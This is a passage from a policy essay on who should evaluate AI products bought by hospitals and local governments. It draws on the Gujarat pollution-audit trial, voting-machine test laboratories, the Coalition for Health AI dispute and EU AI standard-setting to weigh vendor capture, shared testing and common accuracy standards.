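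Meanwhile, hospitals have started using newer tools. In the 2024 survey, a third of hospitals with predictive models did no local evaluation of any kind on most of them, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that the share of US hospitals with generative AI built into their records systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients.

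### Test everywhere, or lend out the testers

Some researchers conclude that each institution has to do its own testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that evaluators must base their work on the setting where people will use a system, and that a test on a different population can make a failing tool look successful. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system check the sepsis model on its own patients.

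A small hospital has too few patients, as well as too few staff, to follow this advice on its own. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year, 4% of them with sepsis, which makes 40 cases. If the model catches 24 of them, the hospital can conclude only that the true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. To estimate the rate to within five points either way, it would need about 370 cases. Collecting them would take nine years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Even an excellent data scientist on staff couldn't make up for the shortage of cases. The hospital could measure false alarms sooner, because it would have over 100 alarms a year to check, but to measure missed cases it has to combine its results with those of similar hospitals.

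Wong and colleagues' study shows how to do that. The four systems agreed on one definition of sepsis and one way of counting, and each ran the analysis on its own records. They then compared results without sharing patient data. Ten rural hospitals could do the same and together collect 400 sepsis cases in a year, if someone wrote the protocol and helped each hospital run it.

This is roughly the second conclusion, that a shared centre should supply the tools and people for local tests. Medicine has shared expertise this way before. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* points to programmes in which stroke specialists advise rural hospitals remotely. The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health organisations, is trying the same approach with AI. In 2024 it started a Practice Network with four community health centres, in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and one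 community hospital in North Carolina. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes the network. Each site picked one product. Two chose AI scribes that write up appointments, two chose tools from their records vendor, and one chose a medical device. Experts at the hub hold office hours for the sites and run monthly sessions on good practice. Kawakami and her colleagues proposed this hub-and-spoke model for local government.

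The network has not yet published results showing whether its sites got better at testing AI or whether patients benefited, but an independent evaluation is under way. The accounts so far are discouraging. A staff member at North Country HealthCare, the Arizona site, complained in Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* that "we can't even adopt any of this stuff". Mark Sendak, who helps lead the partnership, recalled in the interview *Executive Insights* that he had shared a vendor disclosure form with the sites. One health centre replied that if a vendor filled it in, "I don't even know what the answers mean." The invented county would have the same problem with the AI FactSheet.

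Sendak worries more about scale. He told Fierce Healthcare that the network was helping five organisations in a country with 1,600 community health centres and over 6,000 hospitals. One way to reach more of them is to work through existing bodies. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, and the national association of health centres plan to write a playbook and a training course together. The plan would use the regional networks through which health centres already cooperate. It also includes outside laboratories that would validate models, a proposal whose funding has caused a separate dispute. Another way is to ask less of each site. Speakers at the Center for Care Innovations' webinar for clinics, *Navigating the AI landscape for the health care safety net*, said that most organisations don't need an AI team and should train the IT, compliance and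 legal staff they already have.

### Chatbots that share a model

Compared with a sepsis alarm, the county's chatbot is easier to test jointly in some ways and harder in others. A shared test can cover the underlying language model, which nobody has retrained on local records, and much of the vendor's work on it, but it can't cover each county's own web pages.

Local testing is also much easier for a chatbot than for a sepsis model, because a caseworker can tell at once whether an answer about the heating fund is wrong, while a hospital must wait to see who develops sepsis. A chatbot has no base rate in the sense that a fraud detector does, but the mix of questions affects its results in a similar way. If it answers questions about income limits very well and questions about appeals poorly, it will do worse in a county where more residents are appealing.

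Researchers have begun to build shared tests for government use. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes one made for the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies, which is the nearest thing to a pooled evaluator for local government. It rates more than 30 language models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch, in a format meant for non-experts. A small Dutch town could use the ratings to choose a model, but they don't cover the products that vendors build on these models, so the town would still have to check whether a finished chatbot quotes the right parking fee.

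*CIVI* (2026) tests ten leading models on government information from several countries. Correct answers differ by country and by level of government, so the paper warns that accuracy in one country can't show that a model is reliable in general. It cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave illegal advice in several areas of regulation. The test also records how often a model searches the web and whether it cites official pages. Those measures should carry over between counties better than an accuracy score, since a chatbot that habitually relies on unofficial pages will be a risk anywhere.

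Tests are weaker for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) screened 1,304 papers on tests of agents and found none that met all its criteria for public-sector use. The biggest gaps were in relevance to government work and in measuring more than whether the agent finished the task.

As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes about the federal rules, which are well documented and the same everywhere. A better model will still repeat an old address from the county's website. The total number of errors will fall, but more of the remaining ones will be local, so a shared test will miss a larger proportion of them.

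Nobody appears to have published a test of one chatbot product across several local governments, as Wong and colleagues did for the sepsis model. A pool could ask one vendor's chatbot the same 200 food-assistance questions in ten counties. If the chatbot were 95% accurate everywhere, most of the ten scores would fall between 92% and 98% by chance. A county that scored 80% would have something different about its pages or settings. At two minutes an answer and $50 an hour, marking all 2,000 answers would cost about $3,300, and the counties would learn how much of the $60,000 evaluation applied to all of them.

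## Who pays the evaluator

Someone would have to pay to test one chatbot in ten counties. The vendor has the money but also the most to lose from a bad score. Losing one county would cost the hypothetical vendor only $1,080 a year, but if 300 counties rely on one evaluator, a bad report could cost the vendor $324,000 a year. Pooling therefore increases the temptation for capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It also makes capture more harmful, because one lenient report misleads every member.

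Money is the most obvious way for vendors to capture an evaluator. A laboratory that charges vendors for tests has a reason to please them even without bribes, because they can take their next product to a more lenient laboratory. Evaluators can also depend on vendors for experts, since people who understand AI products well enough to test them have often worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. Vendors who sit on the committee that writes the test can argue for questions that their products answer well. Vendors also control the information, since an evaluator can't look inside a system that the vendor won't hand over.

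The best experiment on the first of these routes concerns factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and writes a report. The plants in the experiment normally chose and paid their own auditors. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditing teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could disbar an auditor for a false report.

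Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but the paper estimates that an honest audit cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements.

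The economists randomly picked about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and worked with the regulator to change the rules for those plants. The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Usual rules | Trial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900, fixed in advance |
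| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the second team's |

Near the end of the second year, the economists also sent the second team, without warning, to a sample of plants audited under the usual rules. For airborne dust and soot, the auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the second team found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading passes without seeming implausibly low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

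The trial rules cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the trial rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visit, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the trial plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why they responded most. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual rules enlarge the estimate.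 Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though the economists had evidence that those readings were genuine.

The researchers couldn't measure the effect of each change separately because the sample was too small. They argue that the changes support one another. Auditors could take a higher fee and still accept a bribe if nobody checked their work. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The evidence for a separate effect is clearest for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But the bonus began at every trial plant at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

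A single county could hardly copy this design. It can't afford $60,000 to hire its own evaluator and avoid the vendor's money. If the vendor pays, somebody else has to hold the money and choose the evaluator. Choosing at random requires several evaluators and a steady supply of products, and a one-in-five chance of a recheck only worries an evaluator who does many tests. A pool can hold the money, choose among several evaluators, and supply enough products to give them many tests.

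### What the trial can't show about AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings on pollution may not apply to other sectors. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so two honest teams testing the same chimney should get similar numbers. But two honest evaluators of a benefits chatbot could disagree because one asked harder questions. A shared bank of questions would reduce that problem but not remove it. If each evaluator put 200 questions from the bank to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, their scores could still differ by about four points by chance. A recheck would therefore expose an evaluator who reported a score of 85% as 95%, but it could easily miss one who added two points.

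The regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the trial it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. A county can only stop buying a chatbot, so an honest report might do less to make the vendor improve it.

The plants didn't pay into the fund either, because the economists had raised the money for the study. The trial therefore doesn't show whether companies would accept a compulsory charge, and it dealt with only one of the four routes to capture. An auditor can measure the smoke at a plant's chimney, but someone testing an AI system may need the vendor's permission to do more than type in questions.

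### Laboratories that voting-machine makers pay

Few county clerks can examine the software in a voting machine, so thousands of American election offices rely on the same laboratory tests. In 2002, Congress created the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to accredit the laboratories and certify machines. States don't have to take part, but over 40 require EAC certification or some part of the process, according to a 2020 version of the commission's FAQ. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its machine.

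The laboratories had a poor record when the commission took over. According to the House Oversight Committee's hearing record, *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (2007), CIBER, one of the largest, had tested the software in an estimated 70% of the machines used in November 2006. In July 2006, assessors had found that CIBER lacked the resources to do reliable work and that its reports barely described its tests, and the commission didn't accredit it.

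The commission also didn't publish the finding or tell New York State, which was using CIBER to test its machines. Lawrence Norden, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the same hearing that state officials learned of it from a newspaper the following January (Norden (2007), in *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*). New York had protected itself by paying NYSTEC, a nonprofit engineering company, to review CIBER's test plan. NYSTEC found that the plan had no test methods for most of the state's requirements and no check for wireless devices that could send or receive data. NYSTEC did much the same job as Gujarat's second team, but a small county could not have hired it.

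The manufacturers' money may not have caused these failures, since the assessors blamed CIBER's lack of resources. But another laboratory, Wyle, had told the commission that its relationship with manufacturers was "similar to that between lawyer and client", and a lawyer is supposed to be on the client's side.

Norden supported a bill that would have made manufacturers pay into an account at the EAC, which would then choose a laboratory at random. These were two of the main parts of the Gujarat design, whose trial began two years later. The bill never became law. Since at least 2009, the EAC has held that it has no legal power to collect testing fees from manufacturers. It has said that if Congress gave it that power, it would assign and pay the laboratories itself.

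### California hires its own testers

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired University of California researchers to re-examine voting machines that the state had already approved. Teams of six or seven people read each system's source code, and other teams tried to break in. The computer scientist who led the break-in teams reported that they could compromise all three systems they attacked (Bishop 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). The teams didn't account for precautions that vendors or counties might take, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could have attacked a real election.

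Bowen withdrew approval from the reviewed systems and then restored it with conditions. According to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*, these included tighter security and more auditing after elections.

Another manufacturer, ES&S, tried to keep control of the information by not submitting its InkaVote Plus system, which Los Angeles County used, in time for the review. Bowen therefore withdrew the system's approval outright (Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). Reviewers had finished reports on its source code and security by October, and it regained approval, with conditions, in January 2008 (California Secretary of State, *Top-to-Bottom Review*). A county that could only ask for access would not have had this power over the company.

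California's teams may have found flaws that the vendor-paid laboratories missed because they ran a different kind of test, rather than because the public paid them. Norden explained that the laboratories mostly checked whether a machine behaved as the federal guidelines prescribed under normal conditions, whereas California's teams attacked the machines. Laboratories paid by manufacturers might have found the same flaws if they had been told to break in. The reviewers also weren't neutral about the laboratories. David Wagner, who led the review with Bishop, had told Congress in 2006 that the laboratories were approving machines with security and accuracy problems, according to a copy of his testimony on OpEdNews.

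When institutions pool AI oversight, the choice of tests may matter as much as who pays the evaluator. An evaluator that asks a benefits chatbot only polite, well-formed questions won't learn how it answers a confused resident who types half a sentence in Spanish.

### Voting machines in 2026

The commission has since tightened its rules, and it enforced them early on. In September 2007, it stopped certification work on a Sequoia voting system because the company had hired two laboratories at once, according to Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007).

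The current rules are in the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in March. A laboratory may not certify a system it helped develop. Its testers must declare their assets every year, and a spouse's stake in a manufacturer counts as the tester's own. A manufacturer can't switch laboratories during a test, and no fee may depend on the result. Laboratories send their reports directly to the commission, which publishes them except for parts the law protects. The list of tests now includes attempts to break into the voting system.

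Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories, and under the manual these contracts are not a prohibited conflict of interest. The ban on changing laboratories applies to one product at a time, so a manufacturer that dislikes a strict laboratory can take its next product elsewhere. ES&S says it spends more than $2 million a year on average with the test laboratories. A laboratory has a reason to keep a customer that size, even if every fee follows the rules. Without random retests like those in Gujarat, outsiders can't tell whether that incentive has affected any report.

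In July 2026 President Trump fired the election commission's members, which raised doubts about the future of certification (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*). Much of the core work has continued, according to Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*. This may be partly because, under the commission's published procedures, staff decide whether to certify a machine. But commissioners vote on accrediting laboratories, so approving a new one could be harder.

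On September 28, VotingWorks (2026), a nonprofit manufacturer, announced that it had made the first open-source voting system to win federal certification. Anyone can read open-source code, so a county could ask any expert for a second opinion without the manufacturer's permission.

Public funders can put pressure on evaluators too. Executives of Mojave Research, a company that examined voting systems for the federal government, said in August that their work ended abruptly after they found weaknesses but no evidence that anyone had altered votes. They linked the ending to pressure from a Trump adviser who had disputed their findings (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended*). This is the executives' account. Still, a pool funded by hundreds of counties has some protection, because no single unhappy member can shut it down.

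### The Coalition for Health AI

Health care has had the most public fight over who should evaluate AI. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI for hospitals. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30 laboratories. Its members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Mayo Clinic, and two senior federal health officials joined its board as non-voting members.

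Start-ups and their investors, whom the coalition had left out of the planning, objected almost at once, as Reader (2024) reported for Politico. They feared that laboratories led by big technology companies and hospital systems would control who could sell. Later that year, Republican members of Congress wrote to the Biden administration that the laboratories would lead to "regulatory capture" (Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). By then the two officials had left CHAI's board.

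The coalition never settled who would pay for the testing. When about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, Anderson was telling journalists that two laboratories would open by the end of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

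CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025 but did not say so publicly until months later. Anderson said it did so because hospitals wanted help monitoring AI after they had bought it, more than help testing it beforehand. One of the richest hospitals in the country had told him that it spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. The closest CHAI came to a laboratory was a project in which two medical schools supplied patient data and a company, BeeKeeper AI, used the data to test models for heart failure. Otherwise, CHAI turned to endorsing companies that sell monitoring software.

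According to one start-up, some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are secret, and it isn't clear whether CHAI endorses any of those companies. If it does, it earns more when the companies it endorses sell more, which is a stronger conflict of interest than charging a fixed fee for a test.

In October 2025 two senior health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built and funded CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration had let it regulate them. They said the department would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories or any other regulatory model "that we cannot hold accountable". O'Neill also told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel"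 that pressured start-ups to join (Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*).

Anderson replied that CHAI was neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper, that it had met officials at their own request, and that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller providers (KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*). He had the better argument on power, since O'Neill himself stressed to Politico that the group had no regulatory authority. But the number of members doesn't show who makes the decisions. Microsoft's chief scientist sat on the board at the time, and a company with a board seat has far more influence than a start-up that is only a member.

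The officials objected to laboratories that industry pays for, but they also refused public money for them. That leaves the hospitals to pay, and a rural hospital with no one to test AI probably has little money for a laboratory either.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack. Anderson says that no hospital or clinic left and that several joined. By February 2026 CHAI was replacing its endorsement scheme with a broader "partner program" and had asked companies to stop saying it had certified them. It now works with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The American Heart Association is developing a smaller laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. This field is small, and even a reporter covering it was moving into the industry. Fierce Healthcare disclosed that she had accepted a job at a health AI company,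 not one of her sources, while working on the story.

### Vendors in local government's pools

Kim and Kesari report that the GovAI Coalition bars vendors from its procurement committee. This closes one route to capture. The coalition still works closely with vendors in other areas, and Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 50 take part in its activities.

Some of this contact is useful, because buyers need to ask vendors questions. It also carries little risk while the coalition checks FactSheets only for completeness, since a vendor gains little from influencing that check. The risk would rise if the coalition certified products. The new nonprofit plans to take private sponsorship, and a vendor that sponsored its annual summit for $50,000 would be giving it a third as much as its core grant provides in a year. If the coalition then had to publish a bad score for that vendor's chatbot,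 its staff would know that they might lose the sponsorship. The coalition could avoid the problem by refusing sponsorship from any company whose products it rates.

CAI, the contractor that built New York's Trustmark dashboard, also publishes the figures on its use and hopes other states will adopt it. County officials write the ratings, so CAI can't easily change them. But CAI gains if the dashboard looks busy and successful, and many bad ratings might make it harder to sell to the next state. Before the scheme spreads, counties could ask CAI to declare any commercial ties to the vendors whose tools appear on the dashboard.

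### Paying for AI tests

In the earlier example, testing ten benefits chatbots after every change cost a pool $1.8 million a year. If vendors paid for their own tests, each would owe $180,000 a year, whatever its size. That is more than half the revenue of a vendor with 300 county customers and over five times the revenue of one with 30. Small companies would drop out, as the health care start-ups feared.

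The pool could instead take a percentage of each vendor's public sales, as cooperative contracts already do to fund themselves. At 2%, the vendor with 30 customers would pay $648 a year and the one with 300 would pay $6,480. Raising $1.8 million at 2% takes $90 million in sales, so the fee would have to apply to much more than these chatbots. Large state contracts would in effect pay for testing the cheap products that small counties buy.

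A percentage also gives the evaluator less reason to be lenient. A laboratory that the larger vendor hired directly would risk losing $180,000 a year if it failed the vendor's chatbot. A common fund financed by the percentage would lose $6,480 if every county then dropped the chatbot.

Rechecking chatbot tests is cheap. Marking 200 answers costs about $330 at the rate used for the ten-county test, so repeating one test in five would cost about $2,000 a year. Universities could do the rechecking, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Those colleges never audited the plants in the trial, so they had no customers there to protect.

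Random assignment is harder to arrange because local governments don't yet have even one evaluator that tests AI products for them, while Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw from. A new pool would probably have to start with a single evaluator that the vendors don't choose, and rely on the fund and the rechecks to keep it honest until there are others.

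## Whether a common standard becomes a floor or a ceiling

Even an evaluator with no vendor funding produces only a score. The institutions that rely on it still have to decide what score is good enough, and they have good reasons to disagree. A county with staff answering the phone all day can accept a weaker chatbot than a county that has closed its benefits office.

Critics of joint standards expect them to be set at the level that the least demanding member will accept. Others think a low minimum is far better than none, and that large, strict buyers raise quality for everybody.

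### Five counties and one number

Suppose five counties want to agree on a minimum accuracy for benefits chatbots. Acting separately, they would require 80, 85, 90, 93 and 95%.

If all five must agree, the standard will be 80%, because the first county will veto anything higher. The strictest county then has to accept up to 150 more wrong answers in every 1,000 than it wanted. If a majority decides, the standard will be 90%. Four counties would vote to raise it from 80% to 85%, and three would raise it again to 90%, but only two want 93%. The strictest county then has to accept up to 50 extra wrong answers per 1,000, while the two most lenient counties have to pay for a better product than they asked for. In a voluntary pool, those two can leave.

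The counties could also adopt 80% as a floor and let each member ask for more. But a county that wants 95% would then have to negotiate with the vendor alone, which is what it joined the pool to avoid. Suppose it would cost the vendor $3,000 a year to raise its chatbot to 90%. Each county pays $1,080, so no single county can make the improvement worthwhile for the vendor. The three counties that want at least 90% pay $3,240 between them, which is just enough if they all ask for the same level. The right to ask for more is therefore much more useful if the pool also sets one higher level that its stricter members can adopt together.

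American law on car exhaust has let California seek federal approval for stricter limits than the national ones. Other states may adopt California's limits, but no state may write a third set. Carmakers face at most two standards, and the stricter states don't each have to bargain alone.

### When the minimum becomes the target

A floor becomes a ceiling when vendors gain nothing by going above it. Sébastien Houde found signs of this in *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), a study of Energy Star, the voluntary American label for energy-saving appliances. Manufacturers clustered their products right at the label's requirement and charged more for those that qualified. The clustering doesn't show that the label did harm, since some manufacturers may have improved a product to earn it while others stopped improving once they had it.

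A common standard for chatbots could become both a floor and a ceiling. Suppose five vendors' products score 75, 82, 88, 92 and 96%, an average of 86.6%. A minimum score of 80% forces the worst vendor to improve, and the average rises to 87.6%. But if buyers now see only a list of approved products, the two best vendors may save money by running a cheaper model. If both slip to 85%, the average falls to 84%. The pool could discourage this by publishing every score, so that vendors with better products can still advertise the difference.

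The law can also treat following a standard as enough. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if the company substantially follows the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar one. This rewards companies for looking for problems but gives them no reason to go beyond the framework.

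Sometimes a higher government imposes the ceiling. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that cancelled federal approval for California's newest vehicle rules, and the state sued. Kim and Kesari warn of similar "regulatory ceilings" on state AI rules. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on these rules in 2025, as Royall recounts, but the Senate left it out of the final budget law. Standards that governments set for their own purchases look safer. Trump's December 2025 order calling for a federal law to override state AI laws made an exception for what states buy and use themselves.

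### Raising the places that had nothing

The five counties in the example are unusual because they all have a requirement. Suppose twenty others have none, and their chatbots answer 70% of questions correctly. If each county's chatbot gets 1,000 questions a year, a floor of 80% would spare residents of those twenty counties 2,000 wrong answers a year. Even if the standard lowered all five original counties to 80%, their residents would get only 430 more wrong answers a year than the counties' own requirements would allow. A standard of 90% would spare each of the twenty counties 200 wrong answers instead of 100, but it would do more good overall only if more than half of them accepted it.

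Research on environmental rules gives this optimism some support. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008), by Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer, compared the policies of 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The policies grew much more alike, mostly while governments were tightening them. The main cause was international harmonisation, and communication between governments also mattered a good deal. Competition between countries to attract business didn't seem to play a role. Much of the harmonisation was binding, however, so a voluntary group such as the GovAI Coalition can probably count only on the effect of communication.

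In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict buyers can raise standards for everyone else, which he called the "California effect". Californians buy roughly a tenth of America's new cars, so manufacturers had to learn to meet the state's emissions limits. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and let California go further again.

Local governments have less influence over AI. The United States has about 90,000 of them, and the coalition has just over 900 member agencies, some of them state or federal. That is about 1% by number, though probably a much larger share by population. Even San Antonio, one of the country's ten largest cities, had too little leverage on its own. Sharma and Adler predict that the coalition's standards will spread to companies outside it, which may adopt them to stay competitive or get ahead of future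 regulation. They give no example of this happening.

How far a strict buyer's demands spread also depends on what they are. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that strict rules spread when a company finds it cheaper to make one version for everyone. If a vendor corrects its chatbot's Spanish answers about federal rules because Los Angeles insists, it has little reason to leave them wrong for a small county. But it can easily give Los Angeles access to the logs and refuse the county. It can also run a better, more expensive model for its strict customers and a cheaper one for the rest. Strict buyers are therefore more likely to help small ones by finding mistakes than by negotiating good terms for themselves.

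### What today's AI standards fix

None of the AI purchasing standards in common use sets a level of accuracy.

| Standard | What it fixes | Level of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition templates | Questions for vendors and duties to put in contracts | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Steps for managing risk | None |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Stages of buying an AI system | None |
| Amsterdam's clauses | What a supplier must disclose and explain | None |
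| EU model clauses | Duties based on the AI Act | A blank for the buyer and supplier to fill in |

Members of the GovAI Coalition write its templates in open meetings. Vendors attend mostly to listen, but they also comment on drafts. Only governments whose leaders have formally approved their membership can vote. Sharma and Adler note that larger governments sometimes have an outsized role, which could make the templates stricter than small members would choose. But no member has to use a template as written. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to "selectively adopt" the items that mattered most to them.

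Selective adoption protects demanding members, who can keep every clause and add more. But the group loses much of its bargaining power, because its members no longer make the same demand of the vendor. The coalition's contract addendum requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system. If ten cities each drop one clause in five at random, a given clause has only about an 11% chance of surviving in all ten contracts. In practice, cities probably drop the clauses that vendors resist most, and those may be the ones they need.

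NIST's 2023 framework is the closest thing American officials have to a common reference. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two states could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. Kim and Kesari report that Colorado's Office of Information Technology uses a risk assessment based on the framework to review all uses of generative AI, and they want states to align their contract clauses with it.

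IEEE 3119, a narrower standard from the engineers' association IEEE, takes a buyer through defining the problem, asking for bids, evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract. A county that followed it would be much less likely to forget to test the chatbot, but would still have to choose the passing score.

Amsterdam published its contract clauses for algorithms in 2020. They require suppliers to give the city enough information to judge an algorithm's quality, help it explain decisions to residents, and allow audits. Experts working with the European Commission used them as the starting point for model clauses that any public buyer in Europe can adopt. The model clauses appeared in 2023, with an update in 2025. The buyer and supplier specify accuracy in an annex. One city's demanding terms thus strengthened the wording available to buyers across Europe, though there appears to be no public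 count of the contracts that use it.

A voluntary group can avoid the five counties' argument by leaving the level blank, which also keeps the standard from becoming a ceiling. But the places that most need a standard will find the blank hardest to fill. A large city can work out that it needs 93%, whereas a three-person IT office will probably write in whatever figure the vendor suggests. A pool could print a default, such as 90%, and let members change it. Offices with no view would get a reasonable number, and stricter members could raise it.

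Someone would still have to choose the default and a test to go with it. Royall thinks accuracy, security and transparency are the most urgent to measure, and she suggests starting with existing tests of whether language models are truthful and how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules.

### Who writes Europe's standards

Europe has gone further by giving common standards legal force. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to turn the AI Act's general duties into technical requirements. Once the Commission approves such a harmonised standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but this presumption makes it impractical for most of them to ignore the standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical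 standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. With that legal protection, the minimum standard is likely to become the level companies aim for.

It therefore matters who sits on the committee that writes the standards, but the committee publishes no list of its members. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people, mostly through LinkedIn profiles. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The Commission had told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the count misses many.

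The European Commission has cited a different figure, from a survey the committee began in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. Both counts could describe the same committee if the 24 consultants called themselves independents. Only 54 of the 143 people would then count as industry, leaving 62% in the other groups. The consultants don't have to name their clients publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether they represent industry.

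Headcounts also understate the influence of large companies, because national standards bodies cast the votes and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Similarly, if the chatbot's vendor employed the delegates of three of the five counties, it could choose the standard by majority vote.

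But the committee hasn't simply accepted the weakest text. Large technology companies pushed it to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission could refuse because it had its own specialists. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. A small-business association also leads the working group that is drafting several of the main standards.

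Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, they agreed to exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set. The others were still unfinished on October 21, 2026. These delays contributed to the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

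Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about the secrecy of the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration by the Commission. But two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she was asking the Commission for more openness.

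Even the finished standards may specify procedures more than results. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there". The Commission's checklist for approving standards, by contrast, calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product instead of the company. It will be clear which approach prevailed once the remaining standards, on matters such as accuracy, are finished.

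### When everyone relies on the same system

A common standard can also lead many governments to buy the same product, or different products that fail in the same way. Suppose a resident checks the deadline for a benefits appeal with the county's chatbot, the state's chatbot and a food bank's, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about once in 8,000 times. If they all run on one model and make the same mistakes, that could happen as often as once in 20. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, people who get a wrong answer from one chatbot are likely to get it from the others too.

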